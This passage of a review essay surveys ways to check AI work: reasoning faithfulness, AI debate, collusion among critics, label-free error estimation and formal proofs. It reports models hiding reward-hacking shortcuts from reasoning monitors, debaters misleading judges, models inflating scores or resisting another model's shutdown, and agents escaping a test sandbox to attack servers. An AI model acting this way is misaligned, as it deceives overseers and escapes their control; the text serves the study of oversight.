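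Systems can also fail together because they share an aim. Preparata and colleagues' theorem holds whatever false reports the faulty units give, but only if those units are a minority. Copies of one model with the same harmful aim would all count as faulty.

### Whether written reasoning shows how the model reached its answer

Reasoning models write out their work before answering, and a second model can read that text for signs of a shortcut. This works only if the reasoning is faithful, meaning that it reflects what determined the answer. A mathematical proof doesn't need to be faithful, because it is valid or invalid however its author found it. Faithfulness matters when the checker needs the real reason for a choice, such as whether an agent chose a supplier for its price or because of an instruction planted on the supplier's web page.

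In October 2026, Google gave an example of how training can damage faithfulness. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to a model's written reasoning. The figures for this run come from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). Over the run, signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26 per cent, and the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent. But open discussion of shortcuts, measured by how often hacking-related words appeared in the reasoning, fell by 61 per cent, so anyone who read only the reasoning would have thought the penalty was working.

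In a comparable run without access to the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty was the cause. The run was small and produced no released model. Dragan and Popa cite it as an example of why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

The 61 per cent figure is easy to misread. If the 26 per cent rise reflects a real increase in shortcuts, there were about 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. The model left about 11 of the first 100 unmentioned and about 46 of the later 126, so the number it did mention fell only from about 89 to 80. The model therefore seems to have left more shortcuts unmentioned and written much less about those it still mentioned. A monitor that relied on the model to mention its shortcuts would have missed at least 11 per cent of them at the start and at least 36 per cent at the end.

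Researchers usually measure faithfulness by adding hints to questions. Suppose a model answers B to a multiple-choice question, then switches to C when the question is repeated with a note that a professor favours C. The note probably changed the answer, so faithful reasoning should mention it. *Lie to Me* (2026), which covers 12 models and six types of hint, defines the faithfulness rate as the share of such changed answers for which the reasoning acknowledges the hint.

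*Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) compares models' reasoning with the answers users see. The table covers 10,506 cases in which a hint influenced open-weight models, and shows where they mentioned it.

| | Answer mentions the hint | Answer omits the hint |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning mentions the hint | 32.4% | 55.4% |
| Reasoning omits the hint | 0.5% | 11.8% |

A checker that saw only the answers could have found the hint in about 33 per cent of cases, and one that also saw the reasoning in about 88 per cent. The second figure is probably too high, because the study searched for keywords and would have counted reasoning that mentioned the professor only to dismiss her opinion as an acknowledgement. The models also had little to gain by hiding these hints. In Google's run, which penalised mentioning a shortcut, the unmentioned share ended up about three times as high.

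Hard tasks offer some protection against hidden reasoning, because a model that needs pages of working to solve a problem has to put much of that working into words. A complicated plan to cheat would probably need working too. But some models can control what they write in their reasoning when asked to. According to Cheng, Gemini 3.1 Pro scores higher on a test of this ability than any other current model. Developers may also move more of the work out of the text, where a checker can't criticise it. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026) relays a press report that OpenAI's Astra model would use "recurrent depth", which lets a model do some of its thinking outside the usual written sequence.

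### Why a lie should be harder to defend than to refute

If a checker cannot rely on a model's own account, it can use a second model that is rewarded for exposing the first. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, proposed this in *AI Safety via Debate* (2018). Two AI systems argue for opposing answers before a judge, who may be a person or a weaker model, and training rewards the system the judge picks as the winner. The unstructured discussions among agents described earlier did not reward any agent for defeating another.

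The proposal depends on a lie being easier to refute than to sustain. Suppose a company's ledger has about a million entries (2^20), and the judge has time to look at only one. The entries add up to 50 million, but a dishonest debater claims 51 million. The exchange goes as follows.

1. The honest debater asks for the total of each half of the ledger. The dishonest one has to give two figures that add up to 51 million, so at least one of them must be false.
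2. The honest debater, having added up the entries, points to a half with a false total.
3. The dishonest debater now has to defend that total, and gives figures for the two quarters that make it up. At least one of those is false too.
4. After 20 such divisions, a single entry remains. The dishonest debater says that it is 1,000,340, and the judge looks it up and reads 340.

The dishonest debater has to support each lie with a new one. The honest debater only has to point out each new lie, which narrows the dispute until the judge can settle a question about a million entries by reading one of them.

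Irving and colleagues put this in terms of complexity theory. A judge with limited time who hears one side can settle problems in NP, the class of problems whose solutions are quick to check. If two debaters play perfectly, the same judge can settle any problem in PSPACE, which most computer scientists believe is a much larger class. PSPACE includes deciding whether the first player can force a win in certain board games. A written proof of a forced win might have to cover every possible reply, but two debaters can play their best moves and let the judge see who wins.

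"AI safety via debate" reports a small experiment with images of handwritten digits. The judge was a program that saw only six pixels of each image. When two debaters who disagreed about the digit chose the pixels, the judge was right 88.9 per cent of the time, compared with 59.4 per cent for pixels chosen at random. The debaters could not lie about a pixel's brightness, so the judge always had some reliable evidence.

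### Arguments too long for anyone to find the flaw

The honest debater won the ledger dispute because it could tell which half had the false total. Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano pointed out in 2020 that a debater may know an argument is wrong without being able to find the mistake. They called this the obfuscated arguments problem.

Suppose, for example, that a 600-digit number is the product of two large primes. A fast test shows that it is not prime, but there is no known practical way to find its factors on an ordinary computer. The dishonest debater claims that the number is prime, divides the possible factors into a thousand ranges, and states separately for each range that it contains no factor. The honest debater knows that at least one of the statements about the ranges is false, but not which one. If only one is false, a random challenge has a one in a thousand chance of picking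 it, and the dishonest debater can then divide that range again.

In this example, the honest debater could show the judge the fast test instead. The problem is serious for questions with no such shortcut. The judge can't reject every long argument in which nobody has found a flaw, because sound long arguments look the same.

Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras proposed a reply in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025). One system, the prover, argues for a claim, and the other, the estimator, does not have to find the flaw. A simplified version of the debate has four steps.

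1. The prover breaks its claim into smaller claims.
2. The estimator gives each smaller claim a probability of being true.
3. The prover picks one that it thinks the estimator has misjudged, and says whether the probability is too high or too low.
4. The two repeat the process on that claim until it is simple enough for the judge to check.

Suppose an argument has a thousand necessary steps, one of which is false, and neither the prover nor the estimator can tell which. The estimator gives each step a probability of 0.999. That implies one false step on average, so the estimates give the judge no reason to accept the conclusion. To win, the prover would have to find a step that the estimator has badly misjudged, which it can't do without knowing where the flaw is. It could argue that a particular step deserves a probability of 1 rather than 0.999, but that small a correction would gain it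 almost nothing.

The drawback is that a sound argument can fail in the same way. If a correct conclusion depends on a thousand true steps, and nobody can be more than 99.9 per cent sure of any of them, the estimator's doubts add up to the same expected error. The guarantee therefore covers only stable conclusions, which small changes to the probabilities of many steps would not overturn. For those, an honest prover can win with about as much computation as its opponent uses. Nobody has shown how many important questions have stable arguments.

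### Experiments with weaker judges

Early experiments mostly tested reading comprehension, because the researchers could show a story to the debaters and hide it from the judge. They compared debate with consultancy, in which a single system argues for one answer and the judge may ask it questions. In the best-known study, by Akbir Khan and colleagues in 2024, model judges who read debates were right 76 per cent of the time, compared with 48 per cent for those who had neither the story nor a debate. For human judges, the figures were 88 and 60 per cent. Judges were also more accurate with debate than with consultancy. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) reports that many human judges in a 2023 study made mistakes under consultancy because the consultant had obscured the relevant evidence.

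Part of debate's advantage in these studies came from the debaters being able to quote passages of the story that the judge had not seen. In 2024, Zachary Kenton and colleagues tested debate on tasks where the judge could see everything, and it did not consistently do better than letting the judge answer alone. The comparison with consultancy was also uneven, because researchers told the consultant to argue for the wrong answer half the time.

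Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, removed both complications. The judge saw the whole problem, and no model had to defend an answer it considered wrong. A strong model, the proposer, solved a programming or logic problem. Another run of the same model, the critic, either agreed or disagreed with the solution. A weaker judge then decided whether the solution was right. In consultancy, there was no critic. The last column of the table gives debate's gain over consultancy on a 100-point score that gives equal weight to the judge's performance on right and wrong solutions.

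| Task | Debater (problems it solves alone) | Judge (problems it solves alone) | Gain from debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B (73.7%) | Qwen3.5-35B (65.2%) | +14.0 |
| Programming | gpt-oss-120B (67.7%) | gpt-oss-20B (59.0%) | +1.4 |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B (65.2%) | Qwen3-4B (52.0%) | −0.2 |
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro (62.5%) | Gemini 3 Flash (12.5%) | +14.0 |
| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6 (60.5%) | Claude Opus 4.5 (28.8%) | +15.7 |

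Debate helped three of the five pairs, although the first pair's gain fell to 7.3 points with a simpler prompt. In those three, the share of wrong solutions that the judge accepted fell by 7 to 10 points, and the share of right solutions that it rejected hardly changed. The critic could give the judge something to test, such as an input that makes the program fail.

A wide gap in ability between debater and judge did not guarantee that debate would help. Qwen3.5-35B was further ahead of its judge than Qwen3.5-122B was of its own, yet its debates achieved nothing. In the three successful pairs, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge tested the critic's objections. In the other two, critic and judge were about equally good at this, and once a critic had spoken, the judge checked the solution far less often and treated the objection as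 testimony to be summarised. Adding a critic can therefore make a judge less careful. Five pairs are too few to establish a general rule, and the three successful pairs were also the most capable.

Rebuttals made no measurable difference. A single critique brought nearly all of the benefit, so the successful version of debate looks much like the ordinary critics described earlier. In theory, the later exchanges matter most, because a liar has to keep inventing support, but these experiments used models that had not been trained to win debates. Rebuttals might be more useful against a model that had learned to defend wrong answers.

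People may benefit from debate on questions where they start out misinformed. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) recruited 507 people and chose little-known topics in science and technology, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. They had about half of the judges start with a false general belief about the topic. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 then defended opposing statements. Accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent after debate, but was almost unchanged after consultancy, going from 51.3 to 48.8 per cent. When groups of people decided by weighted vote, accuracy rose from 45.8 to 65.3 per cent.

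Judges who are right 57.6 per cent of the time are still a poor check on an AI system, since guessing between two statements would be right half the time. Carro and colleagues also report that the benefit carried over to related questions, where accuracy rose from 50.6 to 58.4 per cent, but that rise was not statistically significant in their own test.

Model judges gave mixed results. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9 to 90.4 per cent after it read the debates, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3 to 78.9 per cent, though the drop could be due to chance. Groups of model judges did no better, whatever their size. When similar models deliberated, a minority with the right answer gave it up more often than a minority with the wrong answer corrected it. When the models were diverse, corrections were more common.

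### Training models to debate

Most experiments instruct models to debate and then measure how well the judge does. The 2018 proposal was to train models by debate, which gives them many chances to discover what fools the judge. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues tested such training at Google DeepMind on competition-style mathematics in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026).

One model played two roles, Alice and Bob. Alice wrote a solution, Bob criticised it, and a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, voted eight times on whether Alice's answer was right. If six votes went to Alice, she scored 0.75 and Bob 0.25, so each could gain only at the other's expense. In the comparison run, there was no critic, so the judge read only Alice's solution. The researchers knew the right answers but used them only to measure the results.

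Without a critic, Alice soon learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted, and her reward kept rising while her accuracy fell. With Bob as critic, the judge's verdicts and Alice's answers stayed accurate for much longer. Her best accuracy was 74.7 per cent, compared with 72.6 without a critic and 77.3 when training used the true answers, so debate closed about 45 per cent of the gap. This gain of about two percentage points is small, and the lasting accuracy matters more, because developers who don't know the right answers can't tell when to stop training.

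The success depended on limiting the length of Bob's critiques. In early runs without a word limit, they grew longer and longer, and Bob won almost every debate because the judge favoured length. A limit of up to 150 words prevented this, but it also stopped Bob from making some objections clearly. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will probably teach players to fool the judge unless developers restrict them. When the researchers weakened the judge further, Alice learned to exploit the judge sooner, but adding a rebuttal round made up for this. Rebuttals may therefore help during training, even though Elasky and colleagues found that they had no benefit without training.

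### Debaters who mislead the judge

A debater with a reason to win also has a reason to use bad arguments when they work. *Towards Scalable Oversight with Collaborative Multi-Agent Debate in Error Detection* (Chen, Niu and colleagues, 2025) measured this on tasks in which a model has to decide whether another model's response contains a mistake. When GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3.1-70B competed in a debate before a judge, the judge did up to 15 per cent worse than a single model. When the judge reported a mistake, it was usually more likely to be right than the single model, but it missed many more mistakes.

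In the transcripts, the competing debaters misled the judge by misrepresenting the task, sounding far more certain than they had reason to be, or steering the argument towards trivial points. In one case, the response under review was a mathematics problem that had to meet a list of requirements, and a debater dismissed the cost of a scooter as unnecessary.

Chen, Niu and colleagues then told the debaters to help each other find what they had missed. The debaters also had to look for weaknesses in their own claims, state how confident they were, and quote their evidence, which a program checked against the text. The judge now did up to 4 per cent better than a single model. Some of the gain may come from the checked quotations rather than the cooperation.

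The same paper contains a proof that if two competing debaters are both dishonest, even an ideal judge gains nothing from the debate. In the ledger example, by contrast, the judge could look up the last entry itself. Whether debate works thus depends heavily on how much the judge can check. It also seems to matter whether a debater has to defend a position it believes is wrong. The competing debaters in the error-detection study were on opposite sides, while Elasky and colleagues' critics were free to agree.

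Cooperation can help correct honest errors, because each model can supply facts the other lacks. But an instruction to cooperate gives no protection against a model that deliberately argues for a false answer. These experiments also used models that were already old in 2025, and stronger models might be better at exposing false evidence or at inventing it.

Human judges respond to style as well. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026), 369 people read debates about detective stories. One side accused the culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. In most of the debates, one side used a rhetorical trick: repeating an early impression, arguing from a fallacy, using needless jargon, or padding its case. On average, these tricks moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them (plausible range 3 to 14).

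The tricks worked even though the underlying evidence didn't change. The average is probably higher than it would be for rhetoric in general, because the researchers kept only debates in which the trick had changed the verdict of at least one of six model judges. They applied the tricks equally to true and false accusations, so the result doesn't show that debate favours liars. Debate would favour liars if honest debaters avoided such tricks or if training taught liars to use them better.

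### Drexler's conditions for preventing collusion

Debate assumes that the two systems compete with each other. If both instead aim to deceive the judge, the critic can respond to a false claim with silence or a harmless objection, and the judge will see the claim survive the debate. Many writers on AI risk have concluded that advanced systems can't safely check one another.

Drexler disagrees. In 2019 he argued in *Reframing Superintelligence* that developers can make collusion fail by how they arrange the systems, and he republished the argument with new comments in *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*. He assumes that any system might lie and gives pairs of conditions under which lying together would be a losing strategy.

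| Makes collusion easier | Makes collusion harder |
|---|---|
| Few systems | Many systems |
| The plot survives if some refuse to join | One refusal exposes the plot |
| Similar histories and objectives | Different histories, opposed objectives |
| Any system can communicate with any other | Information flows only through limited channels |
| Repeated decisions, with each system's actions visible | Single decisions, with little visibility |
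| All the systems know these facts about their situation | Systems lack that knowledge |

Drexler argues that developers have ordinary reasons to choose the right-hand column. Several different systems produce better proposals than one, and varied critics catch more mistakes. A model that stays fixed and does not remember earlier jobs gives more stable results. People would still choose among plans, and separate systems would carry out and monitor the chosen ones.

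Critics don't have to be trustworthy to expose a plot, but their dispositions have to differ. Suppose each of ten critics would join a plot with probability 0.8, independently of the others, and any one of them can expose it. The plot survives with probability 0.8^10, or about 11 per cent. If the ten are copies that always make the same choice, it survives 80 per cent of the time.

### Objections to Drexler

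Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on AI risk, rejected schemes of this kind in *AGI Ruin* (2022). He argued that sufficiently advanced systems could coordinate by reasoning about one another's code, so that a group of them would behave like a single agent even if they never exchanged messages. Drexler's last condition partly answers this, since a system can't reason about other systems it knows nothing about. But a checker has to read the work it checks, and that work carries information about its author, so a model that recognised its own style would know it was checking a copy of itself.

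The diversity Drexler wants may also be hard to get. Developers train leading models on overlapping text by similar methods, and Goel and colleagues found that more accurate models make more similar errors. Similar errors do not imply similar aims, but if a training process produced a harmful aim in one model, it could well do so in others trained the same way. The ten critics would then behave more like copies than like independent jurors.

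Other conditions no longer arise as naturally as they did in 2019. Drexler had in mind systems that answer one question at a time and then forget it. Many of today's agents work on a task for days, keep records, share message boards and see what other agents have done, which puts them in the left-hand column for communication and repeated decisions. Companies could remove these features from the systems that do the checking, though this would be less convenient.

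An honest critic is also useful only if its warnings are believed. If ten critics each wrongly object to 5 per cent of sound outputs, and their errors are independent, about 40 per cent of sound outputs will draw at least one objection (1 − 0.95^10). Someone would then have to pick out the genuine warnings from many false alarms. If the critics are more capable than the judge, this raises the same difficulties as debate. Concrete evidence, such as an input that makes a program fail, helps because the judge can test it without trusting the critic.

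### Whether models protect one another

A checker that accepts another model's error may not have noticed it. To show that the checker is protecting the other model, an experimenter has to give it a reason to do so and compare its verdicts with and without that reason.

*Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (2026), by Yujin Potter, Nicholas Crispino and colleagues, tested leading models on tasks in which honest work would lead to another model's shutdown. Without being told to protect the other model, some inflated its score, interfered with the shutdown, or tried to copy it elsewhere. A checker that inflates scores in this way misses few errors in ordinary tests but many when its verdict has consequences for the other model. The scenarios were artificial, and the models may have been acting out a familiar story rather than pursuing a settled aim. The inflated scores are wrong in either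 case, but the distinction matters for predicting what the models will do elsewhere.

Debate training, however, provides evidence that copies of a model do not automatically protect one another, at least on mathematics problems where neither has anything else at stake. Alice and Bob were the same model, yet Bob learned to attack Alice's solutions when it was rewarded for doing so. Kenton and colleagues also prompted the model to behave badly, and the training rewards overcame the prompt enough for accuracy to rise. The result covers only behaviour that the judge could reward, so it doesn't show what two copies would do if they both expected to gain from a false answer.

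Some tests measure whether a model will undermine the checks on it. Dragan and Popa report that Gemini 4 Argon did not sabotage safety monitoring in tests designed to tempt it to do so, although in rare cases during training it tried to game its own grading. A model that doesn't sabotage monitoring might still be lenient when acting as a monitor. Developers can test for this directly by giving a checker the same flawed work several times, changing only what they tell it about the author and what will happen if the work fails.

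## How to measure a checker, and what can check it from outside

Testing a checker on flawed work is informative only if somebody already knows that the work is flawed. A developer could ask a second model how many of the checker's verdicts are right, but would then need to know how often the second model errs, and using a third model to find out would raise the same problem. The developer therefore needs a source of correct answers other than another model whose error rate is unknown.

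### Labelled samples and planted errors

The most direct method is to collect a sample of outputs, have experts work out which ones are wrong, and count how many of those the checker accepts. Measuring a low miss rate this way takes a lot of labelling. If a checker catches all of 100 wrong outputs, its true miss rate could still be about 3 per cent. To show that the rate is below 1 per cent, the checker has to catch about 300 wrong outputs without a miss. The more accurate the generator, the more outputs experts have to label to find that many errors. If the generator errs 2 per cent of the time, they would have to label about 15,000.

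Labels can also be wrong. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of automatic checkers used in training. It cites errors in 11 per cent of the reference solutions in HumanEval, a standard set of programming problems, and in about 20 per cent of the labels in a widely used set of mathematical reasoning steps. If 5 per cent of the outputs that experts label wrong are right, a perfect checker will accept them and appear to have a miss rate of 5 per cent.

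Planting errors avoids both problems, because the experimenter knows where each error is and can plant as many as needed. In *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, Zhu (2026) assembled 210 short answers to science questions, each with a checklist of ten claims. Each answer contained some of the claims and often had a distractor in place of a missing one, a sentence on the same topic that made a different point. Claude Haiku 4.5 judged which claims were present. It marked 10.4 per cent of the absent claims as present, but only 0.1 per cent of the present claims as absent.

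Those rates depend on how hard the distractors are. Judges from the same model family had scored almost perfectly on an earlier version of the set, so Zhu made it harder to have errors to study. A developer can get a more realistic test by reusing mistakes that the generator made and somebody later found, though this leaves out those that nobody has found.

### Estimating error rates from agreement

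In 1979, the statisticians A. P. Dawid and A. M. Skene published a method for estimating each judge's error rate without knowing the right answers. Their example was doctors who record different answers from the same patient. For yes-or-no judgements, the method works as follows.

1. Take the majority verdict on each item as its provisional answer.
2. Compare each judge with the provisional answers to estimate that judge's error rates.
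3. Use these rates to recalculate how likely each answer is to be right, giving more weight to judges with fewer errors.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimates stop changing.

The method assumes that judges err independently on items with the same true answer. Suppose instead that three judges assess 100 claims and each is wrong on 20. All three are wrong on the same 15, and each is wrong alone on another 5. The majority verdict is wrong on the 15 shared claims, but the method treats it as correct. Each judge disagrees with the majority only on the 5 claims it alone gets wrong, so the method first estimates its error rate at 5 per cent. In a simple version with one error rate per judge, the estimates settle at about 5.3 per cent, although each judge's true error rate is 20 per cent.

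More claims of the same kind would not help, because the method uses only the judges' disagreements. Two judges who err independently, each 20 per cent of the time, would disagree on 32 claims out of 100. These judges disagree on 10, the same number as independent judges with error rates of 5.3 per cent would.

If a fourth judge who makes no mistakes joined the panel, it would disagree with the other three on the 15 shared errors, so the method would put its error rate at about 15 per cent and rank it last. Later such methods handle some forms of dependence, but Gorbett and colleagues point out that they still require some assumption about how errors coincide.

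Other statistics that need no labels may hardly measure the judge. Zhu calculated KR-20, a common reliability coefficient, and got 0.522 from Claude Haiku 4.5's verdicts and 0.523 from the verdicts a perfect judge would have given. In simulations that held the judge's error rate at 4.72 per cent, the coefficient ranged from 0.01 to 0.68, depending on how widely the answers varied in quality.

### A lower bound that needs no labels

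Contradictions reveal some shared errors even when nobody knows the right answers. Gorbett and colleagues ask two models, separately, about a claim and its opposite, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is greater than 72." Exactly one of the two is true, so a model that accepts both is wrong about one. If both models accept both claims, they have accepted the same false claim, whichever one it is.

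Suppose the two models judge 100 such pairs, and both accept the false claim in 10 of them. In 6 of those 10, they also both accept the true claim. The observer can therefore certify that the models share errors on at least 6 per cent of pairs, although the real figure is 10 per cent.

In the remaining four pairs, the models accept the false claim and reject the true one, which Gorbett and colleagues call a flip. The two verdicts don't contradict each other, and a well-informed model would give the same ones if the false claim were the true one, so the verdicts alone can't reveal the mistake.

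The bound is therefore weakest for consistent models. If developers train two models to give consistent answers to opposite claims, the method can certify close to none of the errors the models still share. After Gorbett and colleagues corrected for the models' tendency to answer yes, the method certified between 30 and 78 per cent of the shared errors in written answers. The method also works only on claims with a clear opposite, which a research plan or a long report does not have.

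### When the labels share the judges' bias

Even a labelled sample can hide a judge's errors if the people or models that labelled it share the judge's bias. Suppose a judge gets 10 of 100 essays wrong, and the labellers made 6 of the same mistakes because they also overrate confident writing. Measured against their labels, the judge appears wrong on only 4.

Sunkavalli (2026), in *A Closed-Form Estimator and Diagnostic Battery for Anchor–Judge Error Correlation*, derives an estimate of how far labels share the judges' bias, using at least two judges and two sets of labels. The estimate assumes that all the error the judges share comes from a single bias, equally strong in every judge. If so, the scores of every pair of judges should vary together to the same degree, which a developer can test beforehand. When Sunkavalli ran this test on a panel of human raters and a panel of models from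 six providers, both failed, so nobody has yet validly applied the estimate to a real panel.

The method would still miss some biases. If every judge receives the same badly worded instructions, comparing the judges with one another can't separate the effect of the wording from the other errors they share. Labels from a very different source, such as the result of running a program, are less likely to have the same bias.

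### Running the program

An external check is a test whose result does not depend on a language model's judgment. The most common kind runs a program on chosen inputs and compares its outputs with the expected ones. A pass shows that the program works on those inputs, but it may still fail on others.

Kang and Kim (2026) illustrate this in *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* with an incident from July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke out of an isolated test environment and attacked servers at the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI had tested and validated the environment, but no test had covered the combination of flaws that the agents used.

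Adding tests helps catch faulty code. According to Gupta and Joshi, researchers who increased HumanEval's tests 80-fold found that models' success rates fell by as much as 19 to 29 per cent, depending on the measure. But wrong code can still pass. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software repairs, an automated attacker found a repair that passed the tests but was known to be wrong for 28.5 per cent of the sampled tasks. Having a language model write extra tests introduces the model's own errors. When one model did this, 61.9 per cent of its tests were defective and rejected the correct repair.

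Programs that compare final answers tend to err the other way, by rejecting correct answers. A simple one rejects "0.5" when the reference answer is "1/2". In one audit, four configurations of widely used mathematics checkers accepted from 53.8 to 95.2 per cent of answers that were mathematically identical to the reference.

### What a formal proof settles

A formal proof can cover every input at once. It usually does this with an invariant, a property that is true when the program starts, stays true after every step, and rules out the failure. For example, a program might use a counter to choose one of ten memory slots, numbered 0 to 9. If the counter starts at 0, and each step either adds 1 or, at 9, returns it to 0, then the counter stays between 0 and 9 however long the program runs, so the program can never reach outside the ten slots.

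Kang and Kim identify four places where risk remains after such a proof:

- **The proof checker may have a bug.** In 2026, the developers of Lean fixed a fault in its kernel, the small program that checks each step, which somebody had found with the help of an OpenAI model. A later version fixed three more, one of which an OpenAI agent had turned into two ways of proving a falsehood. In classical logic, one proved falsehood is enough to prove anything.
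- **The underlying theory may be inconsistent.** No consistent theory of this strength can prove its own consistency.
- **The definitions may not match what their author meant.** A proof that a sandbox is secure depends on how the author defined an escape.
- **The model may not match the real system.** OpenAI's tests had treated one component of the July environment as a channel for fetching software packages, but the real component could also send requests to other servers. A proof about the model would have been valid, and the agents would still have escaped.

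Researchers can reduce the risk from a bug in the proof checker by checking the proof again with an independent program. Every proof in a theory depends on the same assumption, that the theory is consistent, which logicians have studied for a century. The definitions and their match with the real system are harder to check, because they are new in each project and no proof checker can assess them.

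### OpenAI's Navier–Stokes theorem

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced on 8 September that the equations can break down. Under a smooth outside force, a fluid that starts at rest can reach unlimited speed in a finite time, although its energy stays finite. Formalising and checking the proof in Lean with GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours. According to Liu, the Lean proof is about 230,000 lines long.

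Lean's acceptance showed that the formal theorem follows from Lean's axioms, but left open whether the theorem was the one people wanted. The official problem can be resolved in four ways. OpenAI proved alternatives C and D, and *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026) explains that both allow an outside force. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) notes that most people have in mind the version without a force. Liu says that Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge posted a heavily AI-assisted proof of that version in November.

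The Lean statement also has to match alternative C. The description of OpenAI's Lean files, *NavierStokesAndEuler*, lists the right conditions, including a smooth force and bounded energy. If the formal version had not required the force to be smooth, a prover could have used an infinite force to produce an infinite speed, and Lean would have accepted a correct proof of a worthless theorem. Someone therefore has to read the formal definitions, and *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* lists this among the parts of the human review that were unfinished in September.

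In the published objection, *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) accept that the Lean code shows the theorem to be correct but dispute that it verifies the proof OpenAI wrote in English. In one lemma, the written proof controls a function using four extra derivatives of its input, whereas the closest Lean result needs five and so is weaker. Elsewhere, both the bound and the argument for it differ. Liu instead describes the objection as a dispute over whether the formal statement captures the informal one.

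A school-level example from the same paper shows how this happens. The theorem is that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The researchers gave GPT-6 Astra a false proof, which factorises the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², and asked for a Lean version. The model found the right factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and produced a valid proof. If a system keeps revising until Lean accepts the result, nothing requires it to preserve the original argument, particularly if that argument is wrong.

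This matters to a mathematician who wants to reuse a lemma from the written paper, since Lean may never have checked the lemma in that form, but not to someone who needs only the theorem. Bastounis and colleagues also prove that no computer program can faithfully translate every mathematical text. This is a worst-case result, so people can still compare a particular statement with its translation.

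Other work on fluid equations shows that "verified in Lean" can cover less than it suggests. Lean has checked every implication in *The Positive Defect Problem* (2026), but the Lean files don't formalise a fluid or the Navier–Stokes equation. Their theorems concern sequences and functions of time, and the equation enters only through the assumptions. The paper states this, but a reader who saw only the Lean label might expect more. For *Quantitative global regularity for Navier–Stokes equations with odd viscosity* (2026), formalisation exposed errors in the text, which the researchers corrected. Lean could not check whether the formal statements matched the paper. The researchers compared some of them with it in AI-assisted audits, without outside human review, so this check relied partly on a language model's judgement.

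One safeguard is to set the formal statement before anyone tries to prove it, in what Lean users call a challenge file. This stops the prover from changing the statement without anyone noticing, but the statement itself may be wrong, as Rute (2025) warned on a Lean users' forum. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit of five sets of formal problems that reported 4,833 faults, including statements that were trivially true and others that nobody could prove.

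Even so, a formal proof greatly reduces what people have to read. In November 2026, Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with Claude and released in Lean. According to Liu, it is reportedly about 17 million lines long. No person could check that by hand, but the hypothesis can be stated in a line or two once the library has defined the zeta function.

### Proofs about 123 software libraries

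Proving properties of software also takes much less work than it used to. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. Smith (2026), in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, reports that the libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that tests widely used software with huge numbers of generated inputs. By comparison, verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years. Claude also found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years, and sometimes had to fix bugs before a proof could succeed.

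The proofs are about compiled code, which is what the processor runs, so they hold even if the compiler mistranslated the source code. But the properties they prove are narrow. A typical proof shows that a test program built from the library, compiled for one type of chip and running one task at a time, cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. It doesn't cover larger inputs or programs that use the library differently, and it doesn't show that the library gives right answers.

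Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, make a similar point about a project at Anthropic in which Claude Opus 5.5 translated a software toolkit into Lean and produced 16 sets of bug fixes. They consider the fixes a success, because writing a formal model forces people and AI systems to spell out their assumptions. But finding bugs this way does not show that the remaining code is correct. Tolmach and Klaus, who work for a verification firm, think the main difficulty has moved from writing proofs to deciding what to prove.

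### Measurements and human review

Claims about the physical world need to be checked by measurement. Persuasive writing cannot change what an instrument recorded from a sample, but the recording still has to be interpreted. A-Lab, a robotic laboratory, reported making dozens of inorganic compounds, but critics later questioned whether it had identified them correctly from its measurements. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) uses this case to argue that an automated laboratory is only as reliable as its method of identifying what it has made. The paper also cites ChemCrow, a chemistry agent whose developers found that GPT-4 could not reliably tell correct results from flawed ones.

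People can judge matters that have no mechanical test, such as whether a definition matches what its author meant or whether a gap in a proof matters. Human review doesn't give the guarantee that a formal proof does, because reviewers overlook errors and are influenced by style. It is also slow, and proofs can be long; OpenAI's written Navier–Stokes proof was 166 pages. Reviewers' time is best spent on questions that machines cannot settle. Careful reviewers can also explain an argument as well as verify it, as nine mathematicians did when, in May 2026, an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture of Paul Erdős about distances between points.

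### What automated research systems let others check

Many systems that carry out research also review their own results. Ding and colleagues examined 24 of them to see what an outsider could check. The code was public for about 83 per cent, but the records or random seeds needed to reproduce a run were public for only 38 per cent. Only 38 per cent came with an explanation of how results were checked for novelty.

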